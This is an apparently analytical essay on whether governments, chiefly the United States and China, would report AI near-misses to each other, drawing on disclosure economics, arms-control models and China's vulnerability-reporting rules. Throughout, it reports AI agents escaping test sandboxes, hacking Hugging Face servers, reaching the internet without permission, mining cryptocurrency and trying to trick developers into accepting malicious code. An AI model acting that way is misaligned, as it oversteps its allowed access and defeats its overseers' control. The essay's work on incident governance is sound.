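# Reporting AI near-misses to rival states: what deters it and what could make it work

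## What an AI near-miss is and who would report it to whom

An AI near-miss is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system came close to causing serious harm, or to crossing a limit that states or companies have agreed to uphold, but did neither. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing have long collected reports of near-misses, because a fault that causes no harm at first may later kill someone. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for spotting and recording near-misses in AI.

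In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when the models broke out and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and said many people called it a warning shot. Chinese developers have had incidents too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors AI incidents in the news, and one of its automatically written entries, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), lists the Chinese developer Moonshot beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, according to *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), developers affiliated with China's Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after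 it had connected to an outside server without permission. Each country therefore probably holds lessons that the other could use. After the July attack, experts called for more dialogue between the United States and China, according to Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

A red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that states or companies agree nobody may cross. The idea comes partly from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, reports agreement across its workshops on six domains, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI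 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists as mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. Agreeing on these domains doesn't set thresholds within them, and most existing thresholds are qualitative. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more precisely one specifies a red line, the further it drifts from the risk it was meant to capture. Unclear red lines also make near-misses hard to identify, because nobody can say how close a system came to a line without knowing where the line is.

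### An invented example

In an invented case, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, is testing an unreleased model. The model leaves its test environment and spends forty minutes on an outside network before the company's monitoring catches and stops it. Nobody is hurt, nothing is stolen or broken, and nobody outside the company notices.

A real event comes fairly close to this. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) found a way to send queries to a public chatbot during an information-search test in which it did not have permission to use the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI published a technical account five days later and paused the training of its most advanced models. In the invented case, the company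 has published nothing, so a rival government will learn of the escape only if somebody tells it or its spies find out.

Whether the invented event is an incident depends first on the agreed limit, because an incident is an event in which harm occurred or a limit was crossed. The example assumes a red line that no model may operate beyond its developer's power to stop it. The company had a near-miss under that line, because the monitoring worked. If the line were instead that no untested model may reach an outside network, the company would have had an incident lasting forty minutes.

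Existing definitions are mostly based on harm rather than red lines, but they disagree too. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near-misses as incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which had Chinese and British co-leads and a Chinese writing group, counts only events with harmful consequences. The table applies these two definitions, and four that Sidhu and colleagues compare, to the invented escape. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the record of an expert meeting in London in December 2025, sets out the OECD's companion term "hazard".

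| Definition | What it takes in | The forty-minute escape |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Events that lead to harm; "AI hazard" is the term for what could plausibly lead to it | A hazard |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Outside the definition |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Three kinds of event that end in actual harm, and one that need not: a model deceiving its developer so as to raise catastrophic risk materially | Inside only if the model deceived its developer in this way, and not in a test meant to elicit deception |
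| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | An incident |
| Wei and Heim | Harm events and near-misses | A near-miss, and so an incident |
| World Internet Conference | Events that cause injury, disruption, loss or infringement of rights | Outside the definition |

The OECD and World Internet Conference definitions are very similar, although the second is not any government's official position. American and Chinese officials could perhaps agree fairly easily on what "incident" means. But an agreement to exchange reports of incidents defined this way would not cover the forty-minute escape.

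### Three cases on the boundary

The Hugging Face attack looks like a plain incident, since OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private material, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The OECD's monitor labelled it an incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Ten days later, in *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), the same monitor labelled a closely related set of escapes a hazard, on the ground that no harm had yet occurred. Software writes these labels and they are not the OECD's official view, so they show little more than how easily the category changes. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the risk level that OpenAI's published policy calls "critical",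 at which the company had pledged to pause development. If so, the attack was a near-miss only in relation to something much worse, such as the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid.

A second case involved almost no damage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known of the episode but had not disclosed it separately. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carries the company's statement that it had regarded the episode as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend) similar to examples it had already published. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within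 weeks* gave that explanation some weight, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the reporting categories under the European rules. But the events closely paralleled those that led to the Hugging Face attack, so there is a good case for calling the episode a near-miss, at least in hindsight.

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory. During its tests in late July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Many were reportedly attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. The institute contained the activity and nobody has identified any resulting harm, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, logged it as an incident. Whether that is right depends on whether a failed attempt to deceive a real person is itself a harm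 or only a risk of one.

The Future Society calls the two approaches "damage-centered" and "concern-centered". Damage-centered definitions are easier to apply but miss early warnings, while concern-centered ones catch the warnings along with a great deal of noise. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around the choice with eight criteria for deciding whether an event needs an international response. One criterion covers closely averted incidents that reveal a failure mode affecting other systems or jurisdictions. This seems the right test for a government thinking of telling another, because it concerns what the recipient could do with the news. But when the researchers ran ten cases through their framework, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents was classed as an "alert", which calls for sharing information, while an alleged plot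 to use the poison ricin, which they had listed as a near-miss, was classed as "discard". The invented escape would be an alert if it met only the near-miss criterion. Another criterion puts any "loss of developer control" in the highest category, even if it causes no harm, and forty minutes on an outside network might well qualify.

### Why near-misses are worth reporting

The first reason is that near-misses tend to outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate they cite is that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, where staff repeat similar procedures many thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and the ratio could be quite different. Still, the worst AI accidents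 that people worry about have not happened, and some would do too much harm for us to wait and learn from them. Any evidence about how they start will have to come largely from near-misses.

The second reason is that causes show up early, in OpenAI's case by about two months. Axios reported that around late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is the best AI example of the value of near-misses, but it also shows that reports alone may not be enough, because people inside the company had the signals and did not act on them in time.

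One piece of evidence suggests that another company might have done better with the same information. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced that a review of its own cybersecurity tests had found three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems (Stuff, 2026). Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the review, but if OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, that disclosure led a competitor to find three earlier incidents.

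However, testing a frontier model produces odd behavior all the time, and only hindsight makes it obvious which oddity came before an accident. Wei and Heim caution that too low a reporting threshold can swamp the system with reports. That is a reason to choose carefully what counts as a near-miss. Few countries have reached that stage. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

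### Reporting, notification and information sharing

News of a near-miss can travel in different forms, and people often run them together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May by an industry body, is useful here. Reporting, in the Forum's account, is a formal message to a designated authority about a specific event that meets defined criteria. It goes one way, from the company to the authority, and usually the law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It runs in several directions, needs no triggering event, and depends on trust. (The Forum's third category, incident response, is the work of containing an event and recovering from it.)

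The Forum expects many near-misses to fall below the threshold for formal reporting and holds that voluntary sharing suits them better. This view calls for some caution, because the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the companies on which a wider duty to report would fall. However, the participants in the London meeting had no such common interest, and the recommendations from that meeting are much the same, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near-misses. The Forum also argues that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report, a point that is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

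The Forum's scheme stops at the national authority. The step beyond it is notification, in which one government tells another, usually voluntarily, that an event has happened. In the invented example, the company reports when it files an account of the escape with its own government. Its engineers share information when they discuss with another developer, over months, how to keep models inside test environments. The government notifies when it tells its rival that a model got out on a certain date and is back under control. A notification can be very short, and much of the diplomatic difficulty is in settling how short it can be and still be useful.

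### Four links, four reasons for silence

A report has to start with an employee who sees something wrong and tells the company. Employees who stay silent usually do so because they fear being identified and punished. Wei and Heim note that this fear persists even where reports are anonymous. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for raising safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

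The company must then tell its own government, but the prospect of reputational damage, lawsuits and regulatory action discourages it. After the Hugging Face attack, the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents, which any company that has had a near-miss will have noticed. In the wiki case, employees had known about the agents for weeks, Nolan (2026) reported, and OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behavior, described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Laws in California and the European Union require some reports, but mostly after harm has occurred.

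Companies may also report near-misses to each other, but they worry that a competitor will profit from the news or that talks between competitors will breach antitrust law. The Forum's members, none of which is Chinese, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Organizations that do not compete seem to share news more easily. For example, Irregular, a firm that tests models, told OpenAI on July 29, 2026 about an incident involving OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests.

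The last link runs from a government to a rival government. Governments stay silent here for strategic reasons, not for fear of fines or lost customers. A near-miss report reveals something about what a government's models can do and where its defenses are weak, and the rival may exploit that knowledge. A remedy for one link may therefore do nothing for another. Protection from dismissal can help an engineer speak up, and immunity from penalties can help a company do so, but neither gives a government any reason to trust its adversary. The links also depend on one another, since a government can report only the near-misses it knows about.

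Suppose that in the invented example an engineer tells the company, the company tells its government, and an official now has an account of the forty minutes. Developers in the rival country may be about to run the same kind of test with the same weakness. Would the government tell its rival, and should it?

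## What a near-miss report reveals to a rival

A company writes a near-miss report to help engineers avoid the same failure, but an intelligence analyst may read it too. How much the analyst learns depends heavily on which fields the report contains. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a fairly full set, covering near-misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and procedures that did not work. They would share these with governments, other developers and outside experts, but would share information about how developers build and train their models only with governments. They concede that the two categories overlap, since a state-of-the-art technique for aligning a model is both a capability and a safeguard. The government recipients they name are American and British, and a rival government would have other uses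 for the same fields.

### One report, two readers

Suppose the company's account of the forty-minute escape fills in seven fields. The entries, like the event, are invented.

| Field and entry | What a safety engineer learns | What an intelligence analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training stage: unreleased, halfway through its final stage of training | When in training to tighten containment | That a new model exists, and roughly when it will be ready |
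| Task attempted: breaking into a copy of a corporate network | Which tests need stronger isolation | That the company tests its models for offensive hacking |
| Capability shown: the model combined two unknown flaws in the software isolating it | How strong the isolation has to be | How well the model finds and exploits flaws |
| Safeguard that failed: a relay server for downloading software packages | Which component to check at home | A possible way into the company, and into others that use the same relay |
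| Safeguard that held: an alarm on unusual outgoing traffic | Which defense to copy | Which alarm an intruder has to avoid |
| Time to detection: forty minutes | How fast their own monitoring needs to be | How long an intruder may have before anyone reacts |
| Fix applied: relay removed, packages copied in beforehand | A repair they could make the same day | That this way in no longer works here, though it may elsewhere |

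The first field may be the most valuable line in the report to an analyst, but an engineer could manage without most of it. The fix matters more to the engineer than to the analyst. The conflict is worst over the failed safeguard, because the detail that lets an engineer find the same hole also lets an attacker find it. Redaction would therefore help a lot with some fields and very little with others.

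### Capability, weakness and embarrassment

The table mixes two kinds of exposure, and a third needs no technical detail at all.

Capability exposure reveals what a company's models can do, but not necessarily how the company built them. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could exchange the results of model tests because these show capability with less risk of revealing the methods behind it. This argument only partly applies to near-misses. In a planned test, the tester chooses what to measure and the government chooses which results to share, whereas an honest near-miss report may describe an ability that the company had not meant to reveal or had not known about.

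The second kind is exploitable weakness, which covers the relay server, the alarm and the forty minutes. Several laboratories may run the same isolation software, so a government that reports one company's weakness may also reveal a weakness at the others.

The mere fact that the event happened is politically embarrassing. The rival could raise it at a summit, pass it to a newspaper, or hold it back until the reporting government is already in trouble. If the report leaked, the government would also be embarrassed at home, because citizens would learn that it had told an adversary about an escape and had not told them.

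These exposures fade at different speeds. Knowledge of a weakness loses most of its value once everyone affected has fixed it. A capability stops being news once the rival matches it, which may not take long. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that two leading Chinese models perform on hacking tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. Embarrassment has no such limit, and may be the hardest of the three to plan for.

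### What the analyst infers before reading

The arrival of a report is evidence in itself, whatever the report contains. Suppose the rival's analysts give a 20% chance that the company has a model capable of breaking out of a well-built test environment. They expect a company with such a model to report an escape in any given quarter with probability 30%. For a company without one they put the probability at 3%, because a weaker model occasionally gets out through somebody's mistake. Then a report arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

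P(capability | report) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.03) = 0.060 / 0.084 ≈ 0.71

The heading has raised the analysts' probability estimate from 20% to about 71%. A second, independent report in the next quarter would raise it to 96%.

Now suppose that no report arrives. If reporting is mandatory and the analysts trust the regime, they can take silence to mean that no such event occurred. A company with the capability gets through a quarter without a report 70% of the time, and a company without it 97% of the time:

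P(capability | silence) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.97) = 0.140 / 0.916 ≈ 0.15

One silent quarter lowers the estimate to about 15%, and four in a row lower it to about 6%. The estimates after a report and after silence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the 20% the analysts started with, so if a report would raise the estimate, silence must lower it. A government that joins such a regime therefore reveals a little information every quarter, even when it has nothing to report. Whether it minds depends on whether it wants its rival to overestimate its strength.

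Analysts learn much less from silence when reporting is voluntary. If companies of both kinds file only a third of the reports they should, three months without a report lowers the estimate only to about 18.5%. But a report still raises it to 71%, because the analysts are still ten times as likely to see one from a capable company. A government that reports only now and then therefore reveals as much about capability with each report as one that files every report it should.

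A report would reveal less to a rival if routine incidents also had to be reported. Suppose the regime also covered minor escapes that any developer might have, so that a company with the capability filed a report in 40% of quarters and a company without it in 20%. One report would then raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a company has the capability from 20% to only 33%, provided that the reports looked alike from outside. However, the people who have to read the reports would have more minor incidents to sort through.

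The numbers are invented, and real analysts would have other evidence. They would also have to consider that a government might exaggerate or fabricate an escape to look further ahead than it is. Still, the calculation suggests that careful editing cannot eliminate the exposure if the rival knows who filed the report and what class of event it concerns.

### China's rules on software flaws

The closest real case of safety reports being used for attacks involves ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit, and a zero-day is one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies to report a flaw in one of their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also forbid researchers to publish details before a patch is available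 unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Researchers may not share details with any foreign organization except the product's maker. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the 48-hour requirement as current law.

According to Mok's (2021) summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Beijing's stated purpose for the rules is defensive. They are meant to ensure that companies patch flaws and release information about them promptly, and that they help users take precautions.

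*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go. The ministry's database must share what it receives with the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) and China's national computer emergency response team. That team also runs an older database, which selected partners can access. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the insurer Anthem, and a university center that researches both attack and defense.

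This is good evidence that intelligence officers can see the reports, but the evidence that they use them is weaker. Microsoft noted in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took Microsoft's finding as a sign that early fears had come true. Cary and Del Rosso also think the reports are contributing to attacks, but they point out that less than a year of data is not enough to show a trend, and they do not trace any particular flaw from a 48-hour report to an attack.

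Other evidence comes from related channels. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found statistical signs that the Ministry of State Security had held back serious flaws from a database it runs, probably so that its hackers could use them first. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that chat records leaked from the Chinese company i-Soon mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days found at a hacking contest, which suggests that the contest was supplying the ministry with flaws. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states without qualification that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government, but Congress set up the commission to examine the security risks of relations with China, so it is hardly neutral. Together, this evidence makes it likely, but does not prove, that some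 of the 48-hour reports have helped Chinese hackers.

Cary and Del Rosso also accept that the system probably strengthens China's defenses. If security firms can see all the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. American firms have no equivalent. The rules also haven't cut Chinese products off from the international record. Mosk counted 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026 and found that 94% had an identifier in the common international system. But this count excludes flaws that were never published, which are the ones an intelligence service would want.

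Some of the missing flaws may be in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. The emergency response team published a few hundred such flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso also describe a foreign company that obeyed the rules and reported the flaws in its own products. The company said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products, and that reports from China fell sharply. Any government considering an exchange of near-miss reports would want to know whether it could also send reports and get none back.

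### American practice, and the timing of a report

The United States also keeps some vulnerabilities secret. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) says it was among the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. It uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose to the software's maker and which to keep for its own operations. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says this process generally favors disclosure. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) calls zero-days a strategic resource and asks whether the United States can acquire enough of them to compete with China.

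The United States and China differ mainly in how they collect software flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report the flaws they find to the government and American law does not, so the Chinese government sees many flaws that an American agency would have to discover or buy. But the United States is also centralizing. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). A Chinese official could reasonably ask who in Washington reads the reports Gold Eagle receives. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects AI to find and close many of the flaws that intelligence services now use, which may make those services more tempted to look.

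The Chinese rules are risky for defenders largely because the report comes before the patch. Disclosure after a fix looks much safer, and Mosk has the best recent evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. Software makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. This may be partly because the model found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, so the result might not hold for every kind of disclosure.

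For AI near-misses, this suggests telling the rival about a weakness only after fixing it. In the invented case, the company can remove the relay server within a day. Retraining a model that looks for ways out of its test environment would take longer, so a report that mentions this tendency reveals a weakness that will last for some time. A typical near-miss report is still probably less useful to an attacker than a typical vulnerability report, because a hole in a test environment may expose only one laboratory, while a flaw in a popular product exposes all of its users.

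### How much the rival knows already

One reply to these worries is that the rival will know much of this anyway, from publications, from using the models, or from spying. For capabilities, this is often true. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from Mythos Preview, but the UK AI Security Institute published its test results, which anyone in Beijing could read. According to those results, which Mosk cites, the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three out of ten attempts. If the analysts in the worked example had started with 95% confidence instead of 20%, a report would have raised it only to 99.5%.

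Using a model is a less dependable source of information. Public versions restrict the most dangerous uses, and access can end suddenly. In June 2026 the American government used its export-control powers to withdraw Anthropic's Mythos 5 three days after its release to vetted defenders, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Users also can't learn from access to a model how well the company monitors its own tests.

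A rival's spies could in principle obtain everything in the table, but the reporting government seldom knows what they have obtained. If it assumes that they have everything, it may hand over the one detail they lacked. Even when the rival already knows a fact, an official report can still embarrass the reporting government by confirming it in a form the rival can quote.

The reply is therefore strongest when the model is on sale or outside testers have published its abilities, the weakness is gone, and the event is public. OpenAI's September 20 escape comes close to meeting these conditions, because the company soon published an account of it. The reply is much weaker for the invented case, in which the model is unreleased, nobody outside noticed the escape, and only the company knows that its monitoring took forty minutes.

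## When a government gains by telling a rival

The official who now has an account of the forty-minute escape must weigh what a report would gain for the country against what it would cost. Let q be the chance that the report averts a similar failure abroad, S the harm that such a failure would do to the reporting country, and k the value of the reports it receives in return. Let c be the cost of revealing capability, v the cost of revealing weakness, and d the diplomatic damage. A government that considers only its own interests should report if

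qS + k > c + v + d

The table shows this calculation using invented numbers, with S set to 100 in an arbitrary unit. For the full report, q is 0.05. Officials then remove the model's stage of training and the details of the flaws it exploited from the report. The shorter report is less likely to help anyone, so q falls to 0.03, but it also reveals much less.

| Report | qS | k | c | v | d | Gain against cost | Decision |
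|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 against 9 | Silence |
| Redacted | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 against 4 | Report |
| Redacted, nothing in return | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 against 4 | Silence |

Nobody could estimate these numbers very precisely, but the inequality shows which facts matter. S covers only harm to the reporting country. If a model that escaped in the rival country would do damage only there, S is close to zero, and a purely selfish government has no reason to send a warning except to get reports in return. The best candidates for reporting are therefore failures that cross borders, such as a model that copies itself over the internet or attacks software that both countries use.

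The term q is the product of two probabilities. A q of 0.05 could mean a 25% chance that the rival would otherwise have the same failure and a 20% chance that the report leads it to prevent that failure. A government should put q close to zero if it thinks its rival is nowhere near building a similar model or expects its rival to disbelieve the report.

The cost v depends partly on who else might see the report. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used. The experts also warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. So a government that reports to its rival has to trust the rival's computer security as well as its intentions.

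### Enough detail to help, but not to harm

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One can secretly invest in arms, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too, which leaves both worse off. They can avoid this through a deal in which the first state stays unarmed in return for better terms. The first state can also admit inspectors, allow overflights or report voluntarily. This openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help the other state in a war.

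A deal therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. But if openness has no effect on the military balance, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

The historical evidence fits this trade-off fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore common,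 but it may not have been the main obstacle every time.

Near-miss reporting is easier in one respect, because the reporting government only has to tell the rival's engineers enough to find the same fault, rather than prove that it has kept a promise. In the worked example, once redaction has cut the costs to 4, the report is worth sending as long as q stays above 0.02. But where the most useful detail is also the most revealing, redaction may leave nothing worth sending.

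Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse where the state keeps other secrets in the same place. Inspecting a civilian plant in a country with a free press reveals less than inspecting a military base in a closed one. By the same reasoning, a government would find it easier to report an escape from a commercial laboratory's routine software test than one from classified work. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can cooperate on security while restricting what they share about performance. This seems right if a badly configured server caused the escape, but much less so if the escape depended on the model's ability to find a way out.

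### What a rival can read into silence

The inequality leaves out what a government loses by staying silent if its rival takes the silence to mean something worse than the truth. According to a well-known argument in economics, a rational audience should interpret silence this way.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as much or as little about it as he likes, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have mentioned them. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have promised seven. Sellers foresee this and disclose everything, a result economists call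 unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

Later models relax these conditions. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a fixed cost, and the higher the cost, the better the news must be before anyone discloses it (Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and disclosure costs the seller the price of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then stay silent. Their boxes hold ten apples on average and sell for the price of ten, which is also what a seller with 20 would have left after paying to disclose.

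Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose disclosure would not affect their firms' future earnings. One explanation is that the audience cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who knows nothing. Suppose a seller offers a closed box of apples, and buyers know there is a one-in-ten chance that he has not counted them. If he doesn't state a number, the box sells for the price of about 24 apples, so every seller who has counted fewer than that keeps quiet.

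Near-misses meet none of the conditions for unraveling. Disclosure hurts the government that makes it, and a government may be silent because its companies have told it nothing. A government with no near-misses also can't prove it the way a seller can, by opening the box. It would have to show the rival its companies' test logs, which would reveal far more than a report. The government in the example can therefore stay silent about the escape without its silence revealing much.

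An audience that assumes the worst may also be wrong. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow the regime. American intelligence agencies concluded that the programs were continuing and attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment. They gave too little weight to the possibility that Iraq had another reason to hide things, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

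But costs do not always prevent disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines Verrecchia's and Dye's models by making the cost of disclosure random and known only to the sender. If very bad outcomes are common enough, every sender may disclose despite a moderate cost, because silence would make the audience fear one of those outcomes. The paper also finds that managers publish a good deal of bad news in their earnings forecasts, which a model with a known, fixed cost would rule out.

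This matters most when the rival has already noticed something. Suppose that Chinese network operators see forty minutes of strange traffic from an American laboratory and wonder whether it was an attack. If leaving them to wonder would do the United States 3 units of harm on the example's scale, even the full report is worth sending, because 7 + 3 exceeds 9. Discovery by outsiders may also encourage both governments to report. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, when others reveal more, each sender reveals less if it loses by disclosing but more if it loses by concealing. Governments lose by concealing escapes that journalists and researchers find for themselves.

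### What the news does to the race

So far c has been a loss to the reporter alone. But if both sides are racing to build the same technology, news about capability may change how carefully each works.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

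With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. The risk is lower with private capabilities because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind. Lower enmity can make public capabilities safer than private ones. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% with private capabilities and 67% with public ones.

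In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have net performance k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, and unrelated to the k in the inequality), the first wins with probability

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. Publicity now has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut corners to win. The second effect is stronger only if m is high. In the main example, the two effects balance at about m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. At lower values of m, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

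Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. Sputnik's launch in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was closer than it had thought, and a race followed. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program and did not set off a race. The researchers chose one case to fit each combination of secrecy and closeness, so the cases do little to test the model.

A near-miss report gives a rival some of what had been private knowledge in the race. The United States and China appear to be close, at least in hacking, where the best Chinese models are only months behind. If both governments also believe that a small lead would be decisive, a report that reveals capability could make each less careful, so c should include that danger.

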